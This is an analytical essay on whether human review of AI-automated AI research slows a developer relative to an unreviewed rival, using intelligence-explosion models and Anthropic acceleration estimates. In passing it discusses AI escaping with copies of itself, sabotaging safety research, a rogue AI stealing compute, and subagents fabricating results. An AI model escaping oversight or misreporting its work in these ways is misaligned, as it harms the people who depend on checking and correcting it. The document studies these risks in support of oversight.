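A cautious developer can save time by reviewing less often. If people review after every n rounds, the average round takes w/s + h/n days. With s at 100 and a 14-day review, reviewing every tenth round instead of every round cuts the average from 15.8 days to 3.2.

If people review only every tenth round, a flaw from the first can pass through nine more successors before anyone looks, a pattern that Pistillo and colleagues call a "misalignment cycle". People then have to discard all ten rounds.

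The next table includes the time lost to those discarded rounds. It shows the average number of days the developer needs for each round it keeps, using invented chances of 5% and 20% that a round introduces a serious flaw. The calculation assumes that the check finds every flaw and that the developer then returns to the last sound system.

| Rounds between checks | No flaws | Flaw in 5% of rounds | Flaw in 20% of rounds |
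|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8 days | 16.6 days | 19.8 days |
| 5 | 4.6 days | 5.4 days | 8.6 days |
| 10 | 3.2 days | 4.2 days | 9.0 days |
| 20 | 2.5 days | 4.1 days | 12.6 days |

Very long batches save little time when flaws are rare and lose time when they are common. But checking every round is the slowest choice in every column, so a developer that cares only about speed would never do it. The reason to check every round has to be what a flawed system could do before it is checked, such as escaping with a copy of itself or sabotaging safety research.

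The assumption that the check finds every flaw is also the weakest part of the calculation. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to tell ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. After ten rounds, flaws are harder to detect because the system is more capable and flawed predecessors may have written some of the tests. If the check misses a flaw, the next batch starts from a flawed system, and the developer doesn't know to go back.

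A developer could also let the next round start while people are still checking, and discard the work if they find a problem. If the AI work takes 18 days and the review takes 14, the review adds no time unless the reviewers find something. With s at 100, nearly eight rounds would go by during a single review, so this becomes another way of checking in batches. It also lets a system do research before people have finished checking it, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

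### When review saves time

Review can also make up for part of its delay if people stop false results and bad plans before other work builds on them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that people already have to step in to do this.

In the cycle-time example, review slows progress overall unless a reviewed round produces at least 1.8 times as much real progress as an unreviewed one when s is 10, and 8.8 times as much when s is 100. A review that doubled the progress in each round would make up for its two-week delay in the first case but fall far short in the second. To keep making up for the delay, the benefits of review would have to grow with the speed of AI, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

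Burtsev's model is more favorable to review, because review can change χ. With a at 3 and σ at 2, a challenger that passes on 60% of its potential gain has an R of 0.9, while a cautious developer that passes on 80% has an R of 1.2. The challenger's improvements would shrink from cycle to cycle, however short its delay, while the cautious developer's would grow. Burtsev says that χ can be high even when people are heavily involved, if they evaluate the work efficiently, and low in a very autonomous process whose results fail evaluation. But review would lower χ if reviewers rejected useful improvements or never reached them. The percentages are invented, so they don't show whether review would raise or lower χ in practice.

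Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, provide some evidence about research that people do not direct. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling a language model's personality traits, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data has become less accurate. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to pay for the model and a separate budget for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

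The agents did all the engineering, including debugging their computing setup and running hundreds of experiments, and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the original authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poor, and one called it "highly non-scientific" to draw a general conclusion from a few failed tests.

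Both agents went wrong early. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on the first of its three methods after five. The other rejected six approaches in 14 hours based on small tests, then spent the remaining days arguing that no approach of that kind could work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, even though both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

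An expert reviewing the work after the first day could have told both agents that their tests were too small, with most of the week still left. A brief early check on a project's direction might therefore save more time than it takes. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this, and they suspect that the agents would have struggled to find a better idea even with more time. Their final review was also long relative to the agents' six days of work, because experts had to spend days on each paper.

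The experiment gives less support to the idea that people must catch false results. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agents, which had instructions to check the subagents' work, caught all five without human intervention. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the main agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made many of the same mistakes, although it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. They could not properly test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had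 deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Newer models may make better choices. AI companies may need less of this open-ended judgment than an academic paper does, if most of their progress comes from improving results on well-defined measures.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that similar weaknesses will keep the loop from taking off. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but he expects progress to look more linear than exponential. Agents are good at improving a single measure, he says, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He thinks more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training, for example, lies in the last 1–3% of performance. Each added agent also helps less, because similar models tend to have similar ideas and people have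 to direct the agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 tasks for agents every day.

Lambert also uses Amdahl's law, but he draws a different lesson from it than Pistillo and colleagues, who see people as the slow step that companies will be tempted to remove. He thinks the final bottleneck will be the intuition of the best researchers and the time it takes to run experiments, and a company cannot remove those by skipping review. If he is right, s never gets near 100 for either developer, and the slowdown from review stays close to the top of the cycle-time table. Anthropic's six hours of agent work per employee hour are consistent with his view, since they are well within what he thinks a person can manage.

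A rival that skipped review would avoid the human supervision that Lambert lists as one of the limits, but its agents would still have similar ideas and narrow skills. Anthropic thinks progress could compound even if Claude never develops good research judgment, because each person would be steering far more work. That would help a reckless company, which has people to do the steering. A rogue AI would have to choose its own research directions, which the agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues did badly.

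## Whether AI research by AI speeds itself up

Even a challenger with good research judgment would face another limit, because each software gain takes more work than the last. Its AI research would speed itself up only if better AI added to the research workforce faster than the work got harder.

### More researchers against harder problems

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a toy example. A developer has just enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Each doubling takes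 longer than the last, even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling had taken only three papers, the two researchers would have finished in a month and a half, and progress would have sped up.

The returns to software research, or r, express this balance as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total work researchers have put into it doubles. Suppose people have done 10,000 years of work on some kind of software. If another 10,000 years would double its efficiency once, r is 1, and if they would double it twice, r is 2.

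Once AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers the developer can run. The table shows what happens next if the first doubling takes 100 days.

| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Days taken by the first five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times as much | 100, 135, 181, 244, 328 |
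| 1 | 2 times as much | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| 1.3 | 1.7 times as much | 100, 85, 73, 62, 53 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. When r is 1, the work and the workforce both double, so growth is steady. When r is 0.7, the work grows faster than the workforce, so progress slows. When r is 1.3, each doubling takes 15% less time than the last. If that went on forever, all the remaining doublings would fit into 677 days and the software would become infinitely efficient. Since that is impossible, r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches the limit of its efficiency.

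Suppose a cautious developer and a challenger start level, with the same chips, and the challenger moves 1.3 times as fast because it skips review. At today's speeds, a two-week review slows a developer by roughly that much. After 500 days, the challenger leads by 0.6 doublings if r is 0.7, by 1.5 if r is 1, and by about 12 if r is 1.3.

In the first case, the lead never exceeds 0.9 doublings, because the time the challenger saves yields less and less progress as improvements get harder. With r at 1, the lead grows at a steady rate. With r at 1.3, the challenger is less than four doublings ahead on day 400 but gains about eight more in the next 100 days. These figures are based on a constant speed advantage for the challenger, although the advantage would grow if faster research made review a larger part of each round.

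The economist Charles Jones proposed a standard equation for this kind of growth in 1995, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a version of it:

growth rate of A = k × E^p ÷ A^q

Here A is the efficiency of the software, E is the current research effort and k is a constant. The exponent p is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent q measures how quickly progress gets harder as the software improves, and r is p divided by q. When AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, E rises in proportion to A, so A's growth rate rises with A only if p is larger than q, that is, if r is above 1. The table assumes that p is 1. With a lower p, the fading and the acceleration would both be more gradual.

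### Estimating r from past research

Researchers have to estimate r from work that people did, by comparing how fast the software improved with how fast the research effort grew. For example, Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of many kinds of algorithms, in which the typical one became 28% more efficient each year on large datasets. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year over a similar period. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, which they say to treat with especially great caution.

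They rely more on estimates from Epoch AI, which looked at five narrower fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r | What researchers improved |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Computing needed to play at a given strength |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within a set of limits) | 1.1 | Running time |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Computing needed for training |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Amount of training data needed |
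| Satisfiability solvers (programs that look for a way to meet a set of logical conditions) | 3.5 | Running time |

The chess figure rests on the best data. Stockfish is a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change by having versions of the program play each other. Epoch AI converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced it, and used the number of tests to measure research effort. This gave an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. A loop that worked like chess programming would probably fade, but an r of 1 is only a little more than one standard error away.

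In the other four fields, Epoch had only an average rate of improvement over several years and a count of the people who published relevant papers. With what amounts to one data point per field, the results depend heavily on the assumptions used. All four central estimates of r are above 1, but none by a statistically significant margin. For image recognition, the range is 0.8 to 2.4. At the bottom of that range, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last, and at the top it would take a third less time. For language models, the kind of AI most likely to do the research, Eth and Davidson could cite only a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch, which found r to be at least as high as for image recognition.

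The measures are poor. Counting authors leaves out company engineers who never publish and ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique that became popular in computer vision. If the full group of contributors grew more slowly than the count, the true r is higher than the estimate. If growing supplies of chips caused much of the progress, the true r is lower. An average over several years also hides whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

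The figures for two of the fields also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. A developer can run more AI researchers if each one takes less computing to run, but the image recognition figures measure the computing needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figures measure the amount of data needed.

Jones's equation may also fail when research effort grows very quickly. Economists designed it for whole economies, where research effort grows by a few percent a year, but automation could multiply the research workforce within months. The equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so with enough of them it predicts years of progress in an afternoon, even though experiments would still take time to run.

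Eth and Davidson think r could be up to twice as high as estimated, because improvements to a model after its main training multiply the gains from better training. They allow perhaps another factor of two because software progress also gives AI new abilities, which efficiency figures don't measure. These adjustments raise their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more chips for experiments and a software-only loop would not. With an r of 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and with an r of 2, it would take 29% less time. The adjustments are judgments about as large as the estimates themselves, so they could put r on either side of 1.

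Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) similarly puts the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50%, if people did nothing to slow it. It cites an estimate by Davidson and Tom Houlden of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The chance rises to about 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90% if AI and robots also build them. A rogue AI would find it much harder to get those extra gains than a company or state with its own factories and suppliers.

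Epoch AI does not consider its own figures strong evidence that software alone could drive an explosion, partly because hardware improved at a similar rate over the same years. An estimate for the whole American economy puts r at 0.32, and Epoch got about 0.25 when it repeated the estimate. Software research is clearly more productive than that, but the estimates cannot show whether it is productive enough to drive an explosion on its own.

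Experiments could help more than further study of the historical record. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing and measure how much progress each team makes. They admit that this would be expensive, but a company could save money by varying the amount of AI labor instead of the number of people. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both would cost even less.

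Researchers could also train models with old algorithms on new data to find out how much past progress came from better data, or check whether improvements found on small models still work on large ones. If they usually do, a challenger with few chips could learn a lot from small experiments.

### Measuring the loop as it runs today

An estimate of r assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do part of the work. They use elasticities, which measure how strongly one thing responds to another. If 1% more research effort produces 0.5% more progress, the elasticity is 0.5. When one thing affects a second and the second affects a third, the elasticities multiply, so elasticities of 0.5 and 0.4 give an overall elasticity of 0.2.

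In the research loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. If the elasticities around the loop multiply to more than 1, progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs. If the product is below 1, progress slows unless the developer keeps adding staff or chips. Burtsev's R is a test for the same tipping point that also accounts for gains lost in testing and review.

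Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on each step:

- The response of algorithms to research effort is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capability to better algorithms comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Each doubling of efficiency adds about four and a half points.
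- The response of research effort to capability is unknown, so they calculate how strong it would have to be.

The next doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research effort, so the loop keeps its speed only if those four and a half points double the research effort, which is about 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

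They estimate what a point has been worth since Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code. Over the same period, AI's effect on engineers' work went from unclear to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring of 2026. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency makes research about one and a half times as productive instead of twice. Without extra staff or chips, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last, much as when r is 0.7.

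Both figures are uncertain. The fourfold gain comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people have trouble judging their own speed-up. In another METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would mean only 4% a point.

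The 15% threshold could be wrong too. It uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold yearly growth, counting every stage of development. With that estimate, the same formula would give a threshold of about 7%, which a loop worth 9% a point would already exceed. Another estimate, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, is that efficiency grows 2.5 times a year, which would give a threshold of about 18%.

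Two of the paper's coauthors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft in a later note for METR, where they work. They list several things that could stop an acceleration, such as shortages of data or computing for experiments, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

They also expect the value of a point to change. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the early models could hardly help with research. An average since early 2025 may therefore understate the value of the latest point. If AI eventually takes over the remaining human work, the loop would depend on r as Eth and Davidson define it, which could be above or below 1.

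### The case that the loop is far too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate puts the required increase at less than a factor of two. Their formula gives a gap of Naam's size if the true gain since early 2025 was near the bottom of METR's survey range. A gain of 1.4 times over 16 points is about 2% a point, which would require a loop seven times stronger. Much of the disagreement could be about how much AI helps researchers, which companies mostly measure by asking them.

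According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also argues that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short pieces of research, and that progress will need exponentially more computing and money as it gets harder. He saw no sign that AI progress had sped up, but adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree with part of this. They find that progress has sped up but that each unit of it takes more research spending than before, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but does not rule one out, because the outcome depends on how much harder ideas get to find with each doubling. They get harder to find in every row of the table above, including the one where r is 1.3.

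Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, expects the feedback loop from AI doing AI research to become much stronger. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where a very persistent system that knows the whole field can find many easy gains that people missed. He says that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that it has now solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours.

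Whether that comparison holds probably depends on how easily an AI system can check its own work. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but a new design for a language model may look good in small tests and then fail in a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with tasks like making a trained model cheaper to run than with finding better designs.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

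This difference could make the acceleration real but limited. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad ones, which make it useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities speed up further AI research. AI could become far better at optimizing training code, use that skill to optimize the code further, and still hardly improve at running a business. The researchers expect the first gains in software development, mathematics, games and other work where a computer can check the answer.

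Even if AI speeds up part of its own development, the acceleration could be short. Suppose a training run spends half its computing on each of two steps, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total computing by 45%, and eliminating the step would cut it by only 50%. Progress would be fast at first and then stall until AI could improve the other step too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Some steps also have little room left for improvement. If a piece of code already gets half of the possible speed out of a chip, nobody can do more than double its speed.

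A narrow acceleration might help a rogue AI less than one would expect from a high r, because the AI would also need to obtain money and chips and get people to cooperate. But finding security flaws is closer to the kind of work that would speed up, since an attack either succeeds or fails. A rogue that improved only at coding might still get better at stealing the computing power it lacked. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow progress could become broad, for example if AI discovered a way for models to keep learning while in use.

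### Whether Anthropic has doubled its pace

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research, and the company has been testing whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress. In a document published in August 2026, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document was less definite. The company's central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the overall factor was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

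In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and of about 1.7 times in a later system card.

The newest estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined its data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. They compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points on the company's own version of the Epoch index before and after October 2025. Models improved 1.9 times as fast after that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

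Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes a result that depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later gains, or that its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models. METR also guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

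This weakens Naam's argument that progress has not sped up. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and an analyst with only public models could not have included them in the trend. The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to the newsletter thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Based on the report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

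Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that some of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster. He also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promises a report on where the company stands in relation to its policy.

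A doubled pace does not show that the loop can sustain itself, because companies have also been quickly adding inputs from outside it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, but a company can also speed up research by using more computing to run AI researchers. According to figures OpenAI published in July, the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. Moving work from people to AI can raise the pace once without making each later gain come faster than the last.

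Staff reports of their own productivity point to a stronger feedback loop. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, people with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. By Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a doubling in a few months would pass the threshold if the new model scored less than about four and a half points above Mythos 5. But if staff did 12 times as much useful research, it is hard to see why the models improved only about twice as fast. Either staff overestimated their gains or something, such as waiting for experiments, held back most of the benefit. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks serious enough to prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted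 its analysis of them.

### What a challenger gains below the threshold

Direct estimates of today's loop mostly put it below the threshold, although plausible changes to the assumptions could put it above. If it is below, a challenger that skips review progresses faster than a cautious developer but can gain only a limited lead. In the earlier example with r at 0.7 and the same chips on both sides, a challenger that starts level and moves 1.3 times as fast never gets a full doubling ahead. A challenger that starts behind can still catch up, because the leader is already working on harder improvements. A cautious developer that starts three doublings ahead would lose half of that lead in about eight months and all of it in just under four years.

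Progress can be fast even if it slows over time. If AI took over all the research and the first doubling took a month, Eth and Davidson calculate that an r of 0.7 would still make software about 30 times better in a little under a year. If review slowed a cautious developer only by the same factor of 1.3, the developer would reach that point about three months later, and the challenger would have the more capable system in the meantime.

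If the loop passes the threshold, the same review could set the cautious developer back a dozen doublings. The estimated value of a capability point has been rising as AI takes over more of the work, so a developer that relies on the loop being weak would need to measure the loop's strength again with each new model.

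## How fast an unreviewed loop could run

Measurements of today's loop are a poor guide to its speed once people stop doing any of the research. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates what happens from that point. An AI company deploys AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives it 900 times as much research labor. The company adds no chips afterward, so all further progress has to come from software.

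The scenario also has "no pauses to help humans understand developments", to make sure the AI is safe or to assess legal risk. The results therefore describe an unrestrained rival that also has a leading company's chips.

### The equation behind the simulation

Davidson and Houlden use a version of Jones's equation that includes the computing needed for experiments:

growth rate of S = k × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ ÷ S^β

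- S is the level of the software, and k is a constant.
- L is the research labor, which rises in proportion to S.
- C is the computing available for experiments, which stays fixed.
- α (alpha) is how much progress depends on labor rather than on computing. The middle estimate is 0.5.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work among researchers. The middle estimate is 0.6.
- β (beta) is how quickly improvements get harder to find. The middle estimate is 0.25.

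When the software doubles, so does the labor, which on its own would raise the pace of progress by 23%. Harder problems lower the pace by 16%. Together, these effects make each doubling take about 3% less time than the one before. The p in the earlier equation is α times λ, or 0.3, and r is p divided by β, or 1.2.

A doubling of software here means any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. This is broader than a doubling of training efficiency because it also counts making each copy smarter or faster. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months by this measure. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, shorten that to six months to include improvements made after the main training, and then halve it because a more capable model is worth more than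 extra copies of the old one.

The model also has a ceiling on how far software can improve. Each doubling lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress starts to slow. Davidson and Houlden say this rule could be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early because further gains need huge experiments, or they might stay high until the software is close to the limit.

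### Choosing the inputs

The simulation needs four numbers. Davidson and Houlden set a range for each, drew values at random and ran the model on each draw.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the software ceiling, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
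| Effect of more labor on the pace of progress (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The range for r comes from adjusting the image recognition estimate for reasons like those Eth and Davidson gave. The estimate of the initial speed-up comes mostly from a survey that asked five researchers about this kind of workforce. Their guesses for overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to added computing, so they convert that average into a speed-up of 10 for software alone. When the five researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, the total came to 28. The equation above gives 15, because 30 times as many researchers speed up progress 2.8 times and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower middle value of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already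 have found the easiest improvements.

The ceiling is the least certain input. By one estimate, a person's brain does about 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI able to automate research would take about 10^28. That would make the training 10,000 times less efficient than human learning, though they consider anything from 100 to a million times possible.

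Davidson and Houlden then estimate how far AI learning could improve on the brain's. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years. By the rules that fit language models, that is far too little data for its size, and correcting this might improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and better learning algorithms another 3 to 30. With a few similar gains, the total improvement over the brain is 4 to 14 factors of ten. They lower the top of that range to 10 factors of ten because they suspect some double counting.

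Together, the two steps put the ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten away. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so reaching the ceiling would equal 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that rate. For comparison, training efficiency has improved 700-fold since GPT-2, which is a little under three factors of ten.

### What the simulations found

Davidson and Houlden report how many years of ordinary AI progress the software loop would compress into a short period. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models. Since software has supplied only half of recent progress, matching three years of overall progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software gains, or 24 doublings.

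The last column of this table is not from the paper. It shows the chance that the initial speed-up would be enough if the pace then stayed constant.

| Amount of progress | Time taken | Share of simulations | Chance at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

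Over a full year, the two columns are almost the same. Some simulated loops speed up and others slow down, which roughly cancels out, so the results of about 60% and 20% depend mainly on the guess about the initial speed-up. Acceleration matters much more over four months. Ten years of progress in that time would take a constant speed-up of 60, far above the range, but about one simulation in eight makes that much progress by accelerating.

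Davidson and Houlden tried two variations. In the first, the developer has to train each new generation from scratch and uses some of its software gains to shorten the training runs. This moved the results by only a couple of points. In the second, AI takes over the research gradually over five years, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%. They think the chance rose because this version starts earlier, when r is higher and the ceiling is further away.

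Some researchers conclude that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as today and might be more than ten times as fast. They rule out progress 30 times as fast without a major change in how people build AI.

### Adding review to the model

Suppose we add a review to this model, so that people spend 14 days checking the AI each time the software doubles, and research stops while they do. Software that doubles every three months at the recent pace would double every 0.375 months with an eightfold speed-up. The review would raise that to about 0.84 months, so the cautious developer would take about 2.2 times as long as the challenger for each doubling.

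| Initial speed-up | Days per doubling without review | Days per doubling with review | Speed of the unreviewed loop relative to the reviewed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 | 60 | 1.3 times |
| 8 | 11 | 25 | 2.2 times |
| 32 | 3 | 17 | 5.9 times |

The pattern follows the cycle-time formula, with research times taken from Davidson and Houlden's range. At a constant pace and an eightfold speed-up, 20 doublings take 7.5 months without review and about 17 months with it. If people checked only every second doubling, the cautious developer would take about 1.6 times as long as its rival, instead of 2.2 times.

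If each review takes 14 days, the reviews alone limit the cautious developer to 26 doublings a year, or a little over three years of AI progress. Ten years of progress in one year takes 80 doublings, so the 18% chance that Davidson and Houlden give it falls to zero for this developer. People would have to finish each review in under five days to make it possible.

If r starts above 1, the research part of each doubling gets shorter, but the review still takes 14 days. The next table uses an eightfold speed-up, a p of 0.3 and a ceiling 11 years of progress away, or 88 doublings.

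| Starting r | First 20 doublings, no review | First 20 doublings, with review | First 40 doublings, no review | First 40 doublings, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 months | 70 months | over 1,000 years | over 1,000 years |
| 1.2 | 6.1 months | 15.3 months | 15.1 months | 33.5 months |
| 2.4 | 3.1 months | 12.3 months | 3.5 months | 21.9 months |

With r at 0.6, review makes little difference because the loop soon becomes very slow for both developers. With r at 2.4, the challenger needs less than two weeks for its second 20 doublings, while the cautious developer needs more than nine months. At its fastest, the challenger's software doubles about every five hours. No company could train and deploy a new system that quickly today, so the bottom row probably exaggerates the gap. Even Davidson and Houlden's retraining variation assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter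 as progress speeds up.

The ceiling eventually closes the gap. In the middle case, with r starting at 1.2 and both developers starting level, the number of doublings each has completed looks like this:

| Time since both loops started | Challenger | Cautious developer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| 3 years | 51 | 41 | 10 |
| 10 years | 58 | 57 | 1 |

The challenger slows down first because it nears the ceiling first. After ten years its next doubling takes about two years, so a two-week check would add almost nothing. The cautious developer loses very little in the end, but after one year its rival's software is 20 doublings ahead. By Davidson and Houlden's definition, that is as useful for research as having about a million times as many copies of the AI. The cautious developer would have to get through the first year or two safely before the ceiling could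 help it.

### The research multipliers behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an even faster loop. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes AI going from automated coding to superintelligence in nine months. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that their model gives only a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the group's median forecast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the scenario's method in *Takeoff Forecast*. They first estimated how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next without help from AI or extra training compute. They then divided that time by a research multiplier, the number of weeks of unaided software progress that one week with AI is worth. The last column below applies their multipliers to a 14-day review.

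| Milestone | Research multiplier | Time for people alone to reach the next milestone | Unaided research a challenger does in 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 70 days |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | just under 1 year |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | nearly 10 years |
| Superintelligence at every mental task | 2,000 | none | 77 years |

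In the median forecast, the whole climb takes about 13 months. If people checked the AI for two weeks at each of the first three milestones, the climb would take only six weeks longer. Checking after every doubling adds far more time, but a developer that checks only at milestones would let the AI do years' worth of unaided research between checks.

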